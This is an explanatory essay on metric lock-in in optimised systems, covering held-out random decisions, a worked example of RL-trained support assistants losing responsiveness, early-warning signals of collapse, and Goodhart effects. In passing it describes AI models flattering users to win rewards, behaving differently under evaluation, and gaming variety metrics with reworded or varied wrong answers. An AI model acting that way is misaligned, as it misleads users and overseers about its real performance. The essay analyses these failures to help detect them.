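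Judges may share the metric's bias, as users do when they reward flattery, or they may see only behaviour produced for the test. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. The article recommends using several evaluators with different incentives and checking whether gains on a test match results in real use.

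### Decisions kept outside the optimisation

An organisation can make a small, randomly chosen share of its decisions without regard to the metric, as a recommender does when it shows some items at random. The results show how neglected options perform and can help the organisation judge a replacement metric.

A system that chooses at random can still choose only from the options on its list. A recommender that picks videos at random will discover an underrated piano video, but not that its users would rather have a podcast. Random choice also doesn't make slow weights update faster, although it provides more information for them to learn from.

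Testing a neglected option on a small share of decisions takes time. Suppose an optimised system succeeds 10% of the time and a neglected option would succeed 12% of the time. Detecting the difference with 80% reliability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 2,000 trials of that option. A company that makes 10,000 decisions a day and tries the option in 1% of them needs 20 days. If it spreads those 100 daily trials over 50 options, it needs almost three years.

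The results can mislead if the other 99% of decisions have already changed what people like. Keeping a random group of *people* outside the optimisation avoids much of this problem, because their whole experience differs. These people lose more if the optimised system is better, and friends who use it may still influence them.

### A worked procedure

The following invented example combines three of these tests. A company uses reinforcement learning to train an assistant that answers customers' questions. The fixed metric is the share of customers who press a button marked "solved". The company trains two versions, A and B, which differ only in that A has a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model.

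To set a baseline before training, engineers copy the original model and reward the copy for asking a clarifying question before it answers. They count the updates until it does so in 70% of its replies. Five runs take 38, 41, 40, 43 and 38 updates, an average of 40.

Every 1,000 updates, they repeat this test on fresh copies of A and B, stopping after 400 updates if a copy has not reached 70%. They then delete the copies, so neither A nor B learns from the test.

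*Threshold.* The alarm goes off when a version needs more than 80 updates in two successive checks. This threshold is based on how much delay the company can accept, and it is far outside the variation between the baseline runs. Requiring two checks reduces false alarms but delays real ones.

As a control, the company trains a third version with the same method, penalty and number of updates as B, but changes the scoring rule every 250 updates. None of the rules rewards clarifying questions.

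| Updates | "Solved" score, A and B | Effective number of reply types, A and B | Probe, A | Probe, B | Probe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 8.0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 78% | 3.1 | 42 | 55 | 41 |
| 2,000 | 84% | 1.6 | 45 | 95 | 44 |
| 3,000 | 85% | 1.3 | 47 | 190 | 46 |
| 4,000 | 85% | 1.2 | 48 | over 400 | 47 |

A and B have the same score and the same loss of variety. A has converged harmlessly, because it still learns the new behaviour almost as fast as the original model. B meets all three conditions for metric lock-in: it has lost variety, it learns the new behaviour much more slowly, and its score shows neither change. The alarm goes off at 3,000 updates. Stopping at 2,000 would have lowered the score by one percentage point.

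The difference could arise because A still asks a clarifying question in one reply out of 50, while B does so in one out of 20,000. They can still have the same effective number if B keeps some variety among its other kinds of reply.

The control tests whether the fixed metric is the cause. If the control had also needed 190 updates, the likely cause would have been the length or method of training. Since it needed only 46, the fixed metric is the better explanation, although practice with changing rules may itself have made the control more adaptable.

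To find the cause of B's delay, the engineers train another copy on 200 example replies that contain clarifying questions, then repeat the probe. If the copy now needs about 50 updates, B was delayed by a lack of samples. If it still needs close to 190, its weights are probably slow to change. The engineers should also probe other behaviours, because a model that readily learns to ask questions may still be slow to stop flattering customers.

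### Whether the warning comes in time

In the three-option model, falling entropy gives early warning of lock-in. Entropy has fallen by two-thirds by time 10, when B would need only 2.5 units to catch up after a change of metric. But entropy also falls early in successful training, as it did in the models that Cui and colleagues trained, so an alarm based on it would go off early in nearly every run, including the harmless ones.

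Qiu and colleagues assume that falling variety precedes lock-in. This is plausible and holds in simple models, but none of the cases in the table includes measurements of both variety and responsiveness throughout a training run, so they do not establish it for real systems.

Signs inside the network are no more dependable. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' 106-million-parameter model, the number of attention heads with almost evenly spread attention rose before learning began to slow, but in their 12-million-parameter model it rose afterwards. Even with their main measure, they could identify the start of the slowdown only in hindsight, because they placed it at the lowest point of a smoothed curve, which nobody can recognise until the curve has risen again.

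Truong and Truong make a stronger claim, that some collapses come without any warning in a system's entropy. Their model has $N$ options. In each round it raises every probability to the power $\alpha$, rescales them so that they add up to one, and replaces a share $\beta$ of the result with an even mixture of all options. A larger $\alpha$ favours popular options more strongly, while $\beta$ brings in fresh variety. They prove that an even spread is stable only if

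$$\alpha < \frac{1}{1-\beta}.$$

With 50 options and $\beta = 0.003$, the threshold is 1.003. Below it, a system that starts with an even spread keeps its maximum entropy of 3.91. Just above it, the system ends with 82% of the probability on one option and an entropy of 1.18. The paper concludes that monitoring entropy does not detect lock-in in advance, that late intervention fails, and that prevention is the only reliable strategy.

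Truong and Truong are right that the level of entropy gives no warning in this model, since it stays at its maximum up to the threshold. But their proof also implies that the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears the threshold. After a small disturbance, the deviation from an even spread is multiplied by $(1-\beta)\alpha$ each round. It takes about 7 rounds to halve when $\alpha$ is at 90% of the threshold, 69 rounds at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Anyone who disturbed the system slightly and timed its recovery would see the threshold approaching. Truong and Truong deny that this slowing occurs because the final state jumps suddenly, but a sudden jump doesn't rule out slowing beforehand.

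The jump also takes many rounds to unfold. Suppose $\alpha$ is 5% above the threshold and one option starts at 3%, with the others sharing the rest equally. The leading option takes about 28 rounds to reach 10%, while the effective number of options falls only from 50 to 46. It then takes about 17 more rounds to reach 50%, and the effective number drops to 14. Tracking the leading option's share would therefore give an earlier warning than tracking total entropy.

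Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to fixed metrics. Its options have no scores, so an option grows only because it is already popular, and its result about lack of warning assumes an even spread at the start. A metric that scores some options above others starts to narrow the policy immediately, before any threshold is reached. The model therefore fits systems that learn from their own output better than it fits optimisation against a score.

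The collapse can also be reversed. If $\alpha$ is lowered to 1, the even mixture gradually restores the lost variety, halving the deviation every 231 rounds. The proof implies that a collapsed state can survive slightly below the threshold, so undoing the last small increase in $\alpha$ may not be enough. The paper is inconsistent on this point. According to one remark, every starting point returns to an even spread when $\alpha$ is below the threshold, but in the experiments with a small language model, both the even and collapsed states were possible between 97% and 100% of the threshold. That model also collapsed at settings about 15% above the predicted threshold, an error large enough to make the formula a poor warning of collapse.

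Bouchaud's review contains a case for each side. In the simplest model of a stable system, random shocks of size $\sigma$ push the system away from normal, and a pull of strength $\kappa$ brings it back. Deviations have variance $\sigma^2/2\kappa$ and last about $1/\kappa$. If the pull weakens gradually, both grow, so the system fluctuates more widely and recovers more slowly before it fails.

His counterexample is a restaurant whose customers come partly because it is popular. The owner can keep raising the price without losing anyone until the restaurant's popularity only just justifies it, and an owner who maximises profit will set the price exactly there. One more small increase drives all the customers away, and returning to the old price doesn't bring them back. Attendance doesn't fall before then, so it can't be used as a warning.

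A warning is possible when the ability to recover weakens gradually and somebody measures it. A business that pushes its customers to the limit may be more like the restaurant. Measuring a system's variety can only show how well the system would cope if people discovered that the metric was wrong, not when they will discover it.

### Thresholds and recovery

Battu's model shows how a lost ability can stay lost after its cause has gone. The ability to adapt, $z$, lies between 0 and 1. Exploration, $s$, builds it up, and routine work lets it decline:

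$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\,s\,z^{\gamma}(1-z) - \rho\,(1-s)\,z .$$

Here $\eta$ and $\rho$ are the rates of growth and decline. The exponent $\gamma$ is greater than 1, so people with little ability left gain disproportionately little from exploring. Battu reasons that rebuilding a skill takes mentors, established routines and some existing competence. In the illustration, $\eta = 4$, $\rho = 1$, $\gamma = 2$, and AI assistance $a$ reduces exploration according to $s = 0.85 - 0.6a$. The table shows the stable level of ability, the lowest level from which it can recover, and how fast it recovers from a small setback.

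| AI assistance | Stable ability | Minimum for recovery | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

At 0.583 the stable level and the minimum meet, and above that the only stable level is zero. The recovery rate falls by a factor of 30 as 0.583 approaches, so anyone who tests how fast people recover can detect the coming collapse. Output on familiar tasks may still look excellent during this decline.

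Suppose a team with no AI assistance switches to the maximum level. After 4 units of time, its ability has fallen to 0.10. If it gives up the AI then, it recovers fully, because its ability is still above the 0.05 minimum for recovery. After 6 units, its ability is about 0.025 and keeps declining even without the AI. To recover, the team could then use training to lift its ability above 0.05, after which ordinary work would restore the rest, or it could explore more than it did originally. Raising $s$ from 0.85 to 0.95 for a while lowers the minimum to about 0.013.

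The result depends on $\gamma$ being greater than 1. If $\gamma$ were exactly 1, a team with any ability left would recover as soon as it stopped using the AI. Battu gives reasons for the assumption but no measurements, and the model's numbers are illustrative. The model also predicts the opposite effect for AI tools that lead people to explore more.

Trained models may have similar thresholds for a different reason. Once a model almost never samples the newly rewarded answer, correcting the reward may not be enough, and developers may have to supply examples of that answer or go back to an earlier copy of the model.

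### When the indicator becomes a target

Rewarding variety, or releasing only models that pass a test of responsiveness, would turn the indicator into another proxy. A model rewarded for a high effective number could raise it by varying its wording or producing a range of wrong answers. A team that always tests responsiveness with the same new target could preserve that one behaviour while the model's other behaviour narrows. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz therefore recommend reporting measures such as repetition alongside the score without including them in it.

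That protection is incomplete, because developers who see a published measure may choose the models that do well on it. Changing the probes and keeping some secret makes this harder. An article in Issues in Science and Technology recommends sunset clauses, under which a test expires unless somebody shows that it still measures what it should. The article also lists signs that a test is becoming less useful, such as a sudden increase in near-perfect scores or shrinking differences between the best systems.
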